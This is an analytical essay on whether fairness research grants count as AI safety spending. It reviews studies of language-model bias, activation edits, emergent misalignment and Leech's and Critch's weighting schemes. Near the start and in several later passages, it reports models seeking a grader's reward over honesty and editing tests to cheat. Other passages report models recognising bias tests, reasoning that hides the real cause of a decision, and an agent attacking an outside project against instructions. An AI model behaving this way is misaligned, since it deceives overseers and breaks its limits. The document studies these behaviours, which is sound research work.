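A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint (versions of a model saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

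| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared when the documents concerned trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader over users and over leadership more often than earlier ones did. Choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little, which is evidence that later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everyone. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

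Højmark and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shifts were 15 and 2 points.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. A released model would also have had safety training, which might reduce reward-seeking. The researchers suspect that safety training may not remove it, because a model that seeks reward can do well in that training too.

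A developer could therefore build fairness into the reward and still get a model that aims for a high score rather than fairness. Suppose the reward model penalizes worse answers for one group of users. A chatbot that learned to serve the groups equally would earn the same reward as one that learned to do so only where a grader seemed likely to check. Choi and colleagues' theorem about fair rewards doesn't rule out the second chatbot, because it describes the ideal result of fine-tuning on every prompt, and real training covers only a sample.

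The late checkpoint complicates this argument because it broke its promise 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, less often than the early one. (The documents may have lowered all the rates somewhat by drawing attention to honesty.) What a grader rewards therefore strongly affects how a reward-seeking model behaves, at least while the model expects grading. A fairer reward could produce fairer behavior under supervision, but that would be weak evidence about how the model behaves unsupervised.

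If applied consistently, this objection would also exclude ordinary work on reward models, leaving a spending total narrower than most totals that already use a narrow definition of AI safety. The total would still include studies like this one, which try to identify a model's goals.

### Fairness frameworks and general-purpose models

Even a model that tried to be fair would need a workable standard of fairness. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing technical frameworks do not provide one for general-purpose large language models (LLMs). Earlier proofs showed that several fairness metrics conflict with one another. Anthis and colleagues make the stronger claim that achieving even one of them across all of a model's uses is intractable.

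The simplest framework, fairness through unawareness, leaves group membership out of the input. A lender can do this by deleting the gender column from its data, but language models learn from ordinary text, where such information is everywhere. They can often guess a writer's age, location and gender from forum posts. Removing the clues also damages the text. For example, a story about a traveler in South America may mention a childhood in Portugal to hint that the trip was to Brazil.

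Group fairness metrics, such as demographic parity and equalized odds, require a population in which to compare rates. A court can check a risk tool on local defendants, but a chatbot has no such population because people use it in many places for many purposes. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population it might encounter. Individual fairness, which requires similar outputs for similar people, would need a measure of similarity suited to every use. Counterfactual fairness requires that the output would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. To check that, researchers would have to understand the causes at work in every task.

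Another approach removes group information from a model's internal representation of a person, as Boddeti's NSF-Amazon project tries to do with faces. Lenders should usually ignore gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether they are pregnant. Removing this information for lending would make a general model worse at medicine, and removing every sensitive trait would leave it with little it could do well. Boddeti's project largely avoids this problem because a face-recognition system is built for a much narrower task.

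Fairness in search engines can include giving the people who produce content a fair share of attention. A chatbot that explains how to roast coffee beans may send nobody to the websites it learned from. Those websites could then have equal exposure because none of them receives any.

Two fair models can also form an unfair system. Suppose two hiring tools each pass half of group A and half of group B, and an employer interviews only people who pass both. If the tools pass the same people in group A but choose independently in group B, half of group A gets an interview and only a quarter of group B does. Each tool satisfies demographic parity, but the combination does not. This problem is especially relevant to agents, which may call on several other models during a task.

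Anthis and colleagues recommend three lines of work instead. They want developers to share information about how people use their models, so that outsiders can test realistic cases. They want evaluations designed for particular uses and their possible harms. They also suggest using AI systems to help, including by building fairness frameworks into methods such as RLHF, because people cannot design a separate evaluation for every combination of use and population. They warn that a model used to enforce fairness could reinforce its own blind spots.

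"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument, which the researchers did not develop mathematically. They also leave open how far a model could partly satisfy the metrics and whether a new framework could avoid the problems. A fairness metric still makes sense when an employer uses a language model only to screen applicants for one job, because the decision is fixed and the employer can often identify the groups. The argument undermines the idea of certifying the underlying model as fair for every use.

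### What supporters of fairness grants can reply

"Narrow classifier" describes older fairness grants better than newer ones, because much fairness research now studies language models. Anthis and colleagues review tests of whether models write more negatively about some groups and whether they give different advice to men and women. Experiments on bias in language models can also show whether older methods still work, which researchers cannot settle by arguing about assumptions.

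This reply is weaker than it first appears. Anthis and colleagues found that researchers often use a language model like a classifier or recommender, asking it for a label or a yes-or-no answer. Such a study uses a newer model but still examines a fixed decision. Anyone compiling spending totals would therefore need to check what a grant's researchers measure as well as which system they study. A project on how an agent treats people over a long task would answer the objection much better than one that has a chatbot approve loans.

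Supporters can also argue that when a metric fails to extend to general agents, that failure is itself a safety finding. If a regulator accepted a good demographic parity score as evidence that a general agent was safe to deploy, the mistake could be harmful, and research that exposed it would be useful. The same difficulty affects other guarantees. Anthis and colleagues mention that critics of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of advanced models, said developers could not guarantee safety because people modify models and use them in unexpected settings.

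I find no reason to dismiss this kind of work from a narrow total merely because it uses the word "fairness".

A study of where fairness metrics break down would qualify as safety research. But that would justify counting only the grant that paid for the study. An earlier grant to adjust loan models does not become safety research because someone later shows that its metric fails for agents. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* would be hard to include in a spending total because its acknowledgments list no funder.

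### How the two communities see the dispute

Arguments over what counts as safety research also reflect a rivalry between two groups of researchers. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes AI ethics as focused on present harms such as bias, and AI safety as focused on whether people will keep control of very capable systems. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes mainly with AI safety, sees the difference as mostly one of emphasis and blames much of the hostility on competition for attention and resources.

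According to Häggström, people in AI ethics often say that talk of extinction distracts from real problems. Safety researchers, he says, rarely object to work on bias, but are annoyed by demands that they stop talking about existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than discrimination, but said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Someone who agreed with Hinton could support more money for fairness research and still leave it out of a narrow total of AI safety spending.

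Häggström also questions whether one field's gain is the other's loss. More concern about advanced AI could take money from a fixed pool, or it could enlarge the pool by making people care more about AI's effects in general. Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics appeared to grow after publicity about existential risk surged that spring, though other causes could explain this. The other, an experiment, found that people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling ethical problems.

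A spending total can create competition between fairness and safety research even when the two don't compete for funding. Readers may mistake a total that includes fairness grants for money spent on controlling advanced AI, while fairness researchers may see a total that leaves those grants out as a dismissal of the harms they study.

Häggström ends by urging the two groups to unite. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote soon after ChatGPT's release that leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". Users had quickly found ways to make the chatbot produce both racist slurs and instructions for making drugs. A company that cannot reliably prevent the slurs will probably struggle to prevent the drug instructions, so research on making language models follow their rules could serve both groups. That is a good reason to count a fairness grant that studies why models break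 such rules, but not a grant to equalize error rates in a loan model, which cannot break them.

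## Evidence on whether fairness results carry over to large language models

The case for counting fairness grants in the total is stronger if findings about bias hold for large language models, which can work as general agents, and not just for loan models and similar systems. Researchers have partly tested whether the findings carry over, including whether the usual ways of measuring bias still work.

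### Bias tests and realistic use

Developers often check a language model for bias with short, artificial questions. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared these tests, which they call "trick tests", with tasks people might actually give a chatbot. They tested seven models (three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM) for gender stereotypes about 40 occupations.

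One trick test has the model identify who "he" refers to in the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", then repeats the test with "she". A biased model assigns a higher probability to the right answer when the pronoun fits the stereotype. Another test checks whether male or female words are more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and short texts for people learning English. The researchers counted how often the character in each occupation was a man or a woman.

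They scored the results in three ways: how often gender matched the stereotype, how far each occupation was from an even split, and how far the model leaned toward men overall. These scores can disagree. For example, if a model made every accountant a man and every nurse a woman, it would have no overall lean across the two occupations, but each occupation would be as far from an even split as possible.

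The middle-sized Llama 2 model was the least biased of the three sizes on every trick test. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three scores on each of three tasks), while a size picked at random would be the least biased in about three. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a model's bias in bedtime stories was a poor guide to its bias in user profiles.

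This result favors the critics, because bias scores did not carry over even from one use of a chatbot to another. But the study covers one kind of bias in models that are now several generations old, and the nine comparisons are not independent. The researchers also had no trouble measuring bias in each realistic task, so an employer could still find out whether a model treats applicants fairly by testing it on the hiring task itself.

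For fairness results to carry over, the test would have to closely resemble the task the model is used for. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen résumés that were identical except for signs of the candidate's race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open-weight models invited Black and White candidates to interview at nearly the same rate, with gaps below two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture taken from its careers page. The gap grew in all four models, reaching 11 points in one. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

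Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases on Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds caused the gap, but it stayed about the same when they removed those phrases.

Two larger audits followed in 2026. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on race, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each, and 13 models on gender. Models that favored Black-coded names also tended to favor female-coded ones, and the only model that favored White-coded names also favored male-coded ones. This is modest evidence that bias measurements carry over, since a model's result on race helps predict its result on gender. However, both results come from the same hiring task.

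An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

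A result like this could mean that the models are fair or that the test is too weak. The researchers checked by adding artificial bias to the triage rankings. When they added a disadvantage of 0.50 rank positions, the method measured 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish disadvantages of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. With extra data, they ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but they could not rule out one that large in lending or triage.

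The audit also bears on whether a model behaves differently when someone is measuring it. In some rankings, the four applications were identical except for the names. The models ranked all four candidates equally every time, and when the researchers later asked about the purpose of the request, the models usually said it was a test for bias. They may have given ties because they recognized the test. But they also gave ties every time the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and they usually took those for bias tests too. Nearly identical applications and an obvious test always occurred together, so the audit cannot show which of them caused the ties.

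When Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, only 2 percent of the models' responses mentioned, unprompted, that it was a bias test. An auditor can therefore still get a useful answer from these models, but probably not by the classic method of sending identical applications under different names and asking for a ranking.

### Bias in agents

All of these audits examine single decisions. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tried to approximate agents by testing four models in hiring, lending and triage with prompts that called for increasingly independent work. The model either decided at once, reasoned first, simulated a debate between an advocate and a skeptic, or could ask for one more piece of information. In four of the hiring tests, scores differed between groups by more than chance would explain. The differences were small,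 between 0.16 and 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated calls to the same model. White men's names got the lowest scores.

Each test is a single call to the model, which receives no further information even if its output requests some. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that these are not really tests of agents.

They also found a mistake in their own earlier draft that shows how applying a fairness metric to a language model can go wrong. A loan classifier gives the same applicant the same score every time, but a language model may not, so an auditor has to compare differences between groups with differences between repeated runs. In the draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for substantial bias. But six random numbers usually spread out more than two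 do. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest and lowest of six draws are on average about 2.53 standard deviations apart, while two draws are 1.13 apart, a ratio of about 2.25. Nearly all of the apparent bias therefore came from the number of groups.

In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) tested language models on tasks with many steps, such as playing a card game, shopping online and running commands on a computer. Before each task, they told the model to take on one of 23 identities, defined by gender, race or origin, religion, or profession. DeepSeek-V3's card game score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when it was told to be someone from Africa. Scores on the computer and database tasks usually changed by only 2 to 5 percent.

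The large drops are hard to interpret as bias because the researchers compared each identity with no identity at all, rather than with a neutral one. In the card game, 17 of the 18 scores for race and origin were below that baseline. A White identity lowered one model's score by 23.8 points and raised another's by 5.8. Playing any role may distract a model from the game. The results also have no error bars. Finally, the study varies the agent's own identity, whereas a fairness audit would vary the identities of the people the agent deals with.

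*From Single to Societal* (2025) assigned identities to several agents and had them interact. The agents treated those with male or White identities as less trustworthy and favored members of their own group, and both patterns lasted over many rounds. This is closer to discrimination, but the agents were judging one another. None of the three studies follows an agent through a long task to see how it treats the people its actions affect, so they give neither side much support.

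### Repairs and their side effects

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, tested whether training a language model to avoid gender bias affects its bias about other attributes, such as age, religion and disability. They trained three small models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers and no separate reward model. Both the training pairs and the tests came from BBQ, the set of multiple-choice questions that Choi and colleagues used to test chatbots trained with a fairness constraint.

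Only half of the BBQ questions give enough information to answer. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy across attributes after the gender training.

| Model | All questions | Enough information | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +14.5 | +26.4 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.6 | +11.4 | +3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.7 | +5.5 | +2.9 |

On average, the repair helped with attributes it had not targeted. But on questions without enough information, all three models became less accurate about physical appearance, and Llama also became less accurate about sexual orientation and disability. The researchers made about 30 comparisons on these questions, so chance could explain the disability result, which was barely significant. Chance is very unlikely to explain the decline on physical appearance, which was highly significant in every model.

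Fairness researchers had already seen this problem in narrow classifiers. Paraschou and colleagues cite a study of conventional models in which reducing bias on one attribute made the model less fair on others in 57.5 percent of cases on average. Researchers who knew that work had good reason to check language models for the same side effect.

This is evidence that fairness results carry over to language models, but only on a task similar to classification, since a model answering BBQ chooses from a list much as a classifier does. Some of the improvement also had little to do with fairness. Before training, Mistral often failed to answer in the required format, and training on similar questions partly fixed that.

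In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a side effect of ordinary alignment training by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after it. In some prompts, they asked the model directly whether it agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". In others, they asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words like "wallet" and "revolver", without mentioning race.

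| Test | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Paired "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated open agreement with stereotypes but made the indirect associations much stronger. On the second test, a model that paired the words at random would score 50 percent. The aligned model scored only 38.5 percent when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white".

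The researchers think the aligned model took "black" and "white" to be colors, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racial bias did not apply. To test this, they copied a smaller model's internal representation of the words into a new question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or color. The answer shifted toward color with the aligned version of that model, while the two answers were about equally likely with the original version.

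If the explanation is right, making the model more aware of race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues trained the smaller model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly referred to race. Its score on the pairing test fell from 97.3 to 42.4 percent, and it openly agreed with stereotypes less often. When they changed every layer, the model failed to give a clear answer to 16.8 percent of the questions, compared with 3.7 percent when they changed only the early layers.

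A skeptic could say that a model's association between the color black and a revolver isn't about race. The researchers use a broad standard, counting an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. The result with names suggests that the model is much less biased when the subject is clearly people.

Even so, both sides can cite the study. Critics can point out that a model passed the direct test and failed the indirect one, so a good fairness score again held only for the kind of question that produced it. Supporters can argue that the problem may extend beyond bias, since Sun and colleagues suggest that training a model to suppress a sensitive concept can make it worse at noticing when the concept matters. A safety researcher would want to know whether the same thing happens when developers train a model to avoid talking about weapons or deception.

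### Hiring bias as a test of oversight

Bias can be useful even to safety researchers with no particular interest in fairness. To find out whether race affected a hiring decision, a researcher can change the name on the résumé and run the model again. If the decision changes, the name made the difference, whatever reason the model gave. The real cause of most other behavior is much harder to establish, so bias is a convenient test of whether an oversight method can find it.

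Researchers have for several years used datasets from fairness research to study language models. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias, to study stated reasoning, the explanation a model writes before its answer. They found that models often gave stereotyped answers and justified them with other details in the question, without mentioning the stereotype. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies built to study gender bias in predicting occupations. They broke a model's internal computation into parts that people could interpret, called sparse feature circuits. They then removed the parts that responded to gender, so that a classifier relied more on the person's work.

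Karvonen and Marks applied both ideas to hiring. They first checked whether someone reading the models' reasoning would notice the bias, using a keyword search and a GPT-4o review of the explanations. Neither found a case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or gender. None of its explanations for those decisions mentioned either one. This is a direct warning for anyone who hopes to supervise capable models by reading their reasoning. Karvonen and Marks add that stated reasoning may be more reliable on harder tasks, where a model needs to write out the steps to reach an answer.

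They then tried to remove the bias by editing the model's activations, the numbers that represent its input as it works. They did this in four steps:

1. Run the model on made-up cases about people from two groups, and average its activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, the result is a direction along which the model represents race or gender.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
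4. While the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to the midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

For one attribute, the last step is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint. Suppose the averages for the two groups are at 2 and 4, which makes the midpoint 3. If a candidate's activation is at 3.8, the edit moves it back by 0.8, and it does the same for a candidate at any other position. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

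The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the résumé gave only an indirect clue, such as membership in an alumni group from a historically Black college. The researchers had found the directions using short, artificial cases, so an edit developed in a simple setting also worked in a more realistic one.

Some of the best evidence that fairness research carries over to large language models comes from work on erasing concepts from them. Early work tried to remove protected attributes such as gender, and Boddeti's NSF-Amazon project had a similar aim for faces. Researchers now use related edits to change whether a model refuses requests or how honest it is.

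The edit also partly answers the objection that a general model needs information about sex or race for some tasks, such as medicine, because an employer can switch the edit on for hiring and leave it off elsewhere. The edit lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by less than half a point for two of the four models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

It is much less certain whether editing activations would help control a general agent. Karvonen and Marks knew which attributes they wanted to neutralize and had labeled examples of each. Someone looking for a hidden goal might not know what the goal is, and would have no examples whose activations they could average. Editing activations also requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could edit the open-weight models but not GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

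The two repairs also work in opposite directions. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias on their tests by removing information about race, while Sun and colleagues reduced it on theirs by adding such information. A name on a résumé already signals race to the model, but the word "black" in a list of words may not. A developer would therefore need to know how a model represents race in a given task before choosing a repair, because a rule such as "always remove race" would sometimes make bias worse.

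### Who paid for the studies

Karvonen acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the overview of AI safety spending, and Marks works at Anthropic. The acknowledgment doesn't say which Open Philanthropy program made the grant, but a narrow total based on the funder's AI safety grants could include money for this paper about hiring discrimination. Someone who sorted papers by topic would probably classify it as fairness research.

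The same difficulty arises with public money. The European Union funded a paper by Paraschou and colleagues through a Marie Skłodowska-Curie grant called alignAI. A search for grants with "align" in the title would find this grant, and a search for "fairness" might miss it, although the paper is entirely about bias.

Other funders had no obvious connection to either field. The University of Chicago supported Sun and colleagues, Google gave Vohra and Ravikiran cloud computing credits, and two Chinese public science foundations supported *From Single to Societal*. Lum and colleagues name no funder. No program dedicated to fairness appears in any of these acknowledgments.

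Fairness grants may still have paid for earlier methods or datasets that these researchers used. But the studies do not show that such grants pay directly for research on language models, and most of the studies would add nothing to a total of government spending.

### From narrow training to wider misconduct

Fairness research would matter more to safety if biased training data could make a model misbehave in ways unrelated to bias. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of other bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, models trained to write insecure code went on to encourage users to harm themselves, declare that AI should enslave humans and show "rampant sexism". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after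 training on bad advice in several subjects. It also reports that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehavior of a model trained on insecure code.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how much of this misbehavior was discrimination. They trained eight models on 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice, and tested each model for eight behaviors outside the subject of its training. For each behavior, they calculated

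shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave discriminatory answers 20 percent of the time before training and 40 percent afterward, the shift would be 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 0.25. A shift of 1 would mean every answer was discriminatory after training.

Averaged over the eight models, the shift was about 0.24 for discrimination and 0.23 for all behaviors, so discrimination shifted about as much as behavior overall. Most studies of emergent misalignment would have missed some of this shift because they rely on a small set of general questions. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight most common questions, but their discrimination shift was 0.18. A bias test can detect a change that a general alignment test misses, which is a point in favor of fairness research.

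The results varied widely between models. The discrimination shift was 0.70 for Ministral-3-14B, which also lost some general ability, and close to zero for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method had less effect on Qwen because it left one part of most layers unchanged, so the result may be weak evidence of how robust the model is. They also trained each model only once on each dataset and used other language models to judge the answers.

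These results show that discrimination can follow from other bad training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the opposite direction in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained four small models on 1,000 questions and answers about farming and animal breeding, where choosing animals by sex is normal, then asked the models about equality between men and women, for example at work. The share of misaligned answers rose from between 0.6 and 3.4 percent before training to between 29 and 51 percent afterward.

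The damage mostly stayed within that subject. On a standard test for emergent misalignment, the models gave bad answers less than 2 percent of the time. Bad answers about privacy increased somewhat, from 0.2–2.4 percent to 3.6–8.9 percent. This favors the critics, because a large change in how models treated men and women had little effect on their wider conduct. However, the training data was advice about breeding cattle, which did not discriminate against people and was not harmful in itself, unlike the insecure code in the original experiments. Training models on examples of deliberate discrimination might affect their wider conduct more.

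Bakman and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. In a version of the experiment about privacy, mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the number of original training examples, did not reliably help, but adding examples about privacy did. If the same is true of gender, developers cannot count on general safety training to prevent discrimination and will need some work aimed directly at it.

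### The experiment that is missing

Across these studies, methods and warnings from fairness research carried over to language models better than bias scores did. A low bias score on one test poorly predicted a model's behavior on another. But changing a name to find the cause of a decision worked on language models, as did removing a protected attribute from a model's internal representation. The advice to check other groups after correcting a bias also held up. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that answered a question or made a single decision.

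None of the studies tests whether reducing bias makes an agent behave better in other ways. That question matters most to the dispute over totals, because fairness grants fund work to reduce bias, and critics doubt that this work helps anyone control a capable agent. Research on emergent misalignment has mostly examined how the effects of bad training spread, and the effects of good training may not spread in the same way.

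A direct test would start with three copies of the same agent. Researchers would train the first on loan or hiring decisions with a bias mitigation method, perhaps a reward model with a fairness constraint. They would train the second on the same decisions without the method and give the third no further training. All three would work through long tasks with real tools in a closed environment. Some tasks would involve decisions about people, and others would test unrelated limits, such as staying out of computer systems the agent has no permission to enter. The researchers would need to disguise both kinds, since an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently.

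If the first copy respected the unrelated limits more often than the second, critics would have to accept that bias mitigation can help with control. If it only treated people more fairly, the benefit would be limited to fairness. If it did neither, the method would not have carried over to agents. A fourth copy, trained on openly discriminatory decisions, would show whether training on biased decisions leads to other bad behavior, as training on insecure code does.

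When researchers told Claude Mythos 5 not to attack an outside project, it still did so in 12 percent of runs. The experiment would need about 350 runs of each copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 12 to 6 percent.

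## Counting fairness grants in part

Nobody has run that experiment, but anyone who publishes a spending total still has to decide how to count fairness grants. These grants seem to vary in how relevant they are to advanced AI. A grant for learning what people consider fair, for example, is more useful to researchers who train chatbots than a grant for adjusting loan thresholds. Counting all fairness grants in full or leaving them all out ignores these differences. On the middle view, a total should therefore give fairness money a reduced weight or report it separately.

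### Leech's model of academic work

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech tried to estimate such a weight for academic research in general. People who worried about advanced AI often described their field as tiny. In 2017, for example, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Leech thought such figures were too low because they left out academics who worked on related problems for other reasons.

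Leech counted as AI safety anything that helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The model estimates what share of academic AI research meets this standard:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the share of academic AI research that is relevant to controlling AGI.
- C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
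- S is the share that aims at short-term safety, which means making existing systems safe.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety. Work on robustness often does, because a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both unsafe and less useful.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

Suppose, using made-up inputs, C is 70 percent, S is 10 percent, CS is 10 percent and SL is 20 percent. SR is then (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.2), or 3.4 percent. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. If there were 90,000, about 3,060 would be doing relevant work.

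Leech then applied a discount of 80 percent, so that five academics in adjacent areas count as much as one person working explicitly on AGI. In the example, 3,060 academics count as 612 dedicated researchers. A roundup of safety research published in 2019 covered only about 110 researchers, so the academics could matter a great deal even after the discount.

The 80 percent discount comes from Leech, who wanted a lower bound and so set the discount very high "for the sake of argument". It isn't a measured figure, and Leech didn't choose it with fairness grants in mind.

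The model counts fairness research as short-term safety, but Leech's list of relevant areas includes only "(Parts of) algorithmic fairness". If half of fairness research is relevant, and that half counts at 0.2, the weight for all fairness money is 0.1. A compiler who applies 0.2 to all of it assumes that every fairness grant is relevant. Leech did not explain which parts qualify, and referred readers to a longer report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. That report relates 29 research directions to existential risk, according to *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations"* (2020), an announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Critch worked.

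SL appears in both halves of the formula, so if it is zero, SR is also zero, however much short-term safety research there is. Leech accepted this. If short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, and work on one does almost nothing for the other, a gradual discount is inappropriate and the weight should be close to zero. Critics of fairness grants believe roughly this about loan classifiers.

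Leech also distinguished two ways research on current systems could help. It could transfer directly, meaning that a technique that works on today's systems also works on advanced ones built in a similar way. Or it could help indirectly, by attracting people to the field, making AI systems more useful for alignment research, or persuading skeptics that there is a control problem. In fairness research, removing information about race from a language model's activations is an example of direct transfer. A famous study of a biased algorithm might help indirectly, by drawing public attention to the problem.

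Indirect benefits are a poor basis for a spending total. ProPublica's reporting on COMPAS probably persuaded more people than most research papers do, but no one would count its newsroom budget as AI safety research. If a total includes only a fraction of each fairness grant, that fraction should probably reflect only how much of the work transfers directly to AI safety.

### Whether the discount is large enough

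In the comments on Leech's post, a reader named Buck thought there was about a 30 percent chance that Leech was roughly right, but that the discount should more likely be larger. Buck argued that alignment probably requires focused attention, so people who are trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. Leech had listed some notable academic contributions from about two decades, along with two pieces of work by dedicated safety researchers from 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Buck found this hard to reconcile with a discount of only 80 percent.

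Buck guessed that dedicated researchers had done about 70 percent of the work by value. The implied discount depends on how many academics did the other 30 percent. If there were 20 academics in adjacent areas for every dedicated researcher, each academic did on average about 2 percent as much useful work as a dedicated researcher (30 ÷ 70 ÷ 20), which is a discount of 98 percent.

Another commenter, Vojta Kovařík, asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher has never considered existential risk. Kovařík thought the loss might be only 10 percent but would not be too surprised by 98 percent. NSF spent very roughly $16 million a year on fairness research, so the weighted figure would be anywhere from $320,000 to $14.4 million. The top of that range is 45 times the bottom, a far wider spread than the uncertainty in the $16 million itself.

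Buck's objection fits the evidence on fairness research fairly well. Fairness methods have helped researchers train and test language models, but have so far done little to help anyone control a capable agent. The two alignment papers that acknowledge NSF-Amazon awards don't really contradict the objection, because their authors were working on alignment when they wrote them. The papers show that fairness money can reach people working on alignment, but not that people solve alignment problems by accident.

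Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that almost every problem benefits from work on neighboring ones. For instance, little money goes directly to preventing aging, but biomedical research contributes a lot. When 80,000 Hours rates how neglected a problem is, it usually counts only direct effort, and it accounts for indirect effort when it estimates how much progress extra money would buy. It accepts a weighted measure as an alternative, provided people apply it consistently.

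A compiler who weights fairness at 0.2 has no reason to leave out robustness, interpretability and privacy. NSF's trustworthy AI funding was an estimated $80 million to $120 million a year, and 0.2 of that is $16 million to $24 million, at least five times the $3.2 million for fairness alone. A single weight would also hide large differences within each field. A commenter who worked on medical AI guessed that more than 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions was irrelevant to existential safety, but considered the rest valuable and neglected.

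Leech later reviewed the post and the responses to it, and concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". The same seems roughly true of fairness grants, since there is a good argument that some of the money is partly relevant but no good evidence for any particular fraction.

### Critch's scores

Leech treated explicit work on AGI as the standard and gave all other work less weight. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, nearly reversed that order. Critch scored ten research areas from 0 to 10 on how much they help with existential safety, which means preventing AI risks that are morally as serious as human extinction. Critch also rated how much a researcher would learn from working in each area and how neglected it was in 2020.

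| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |
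| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |

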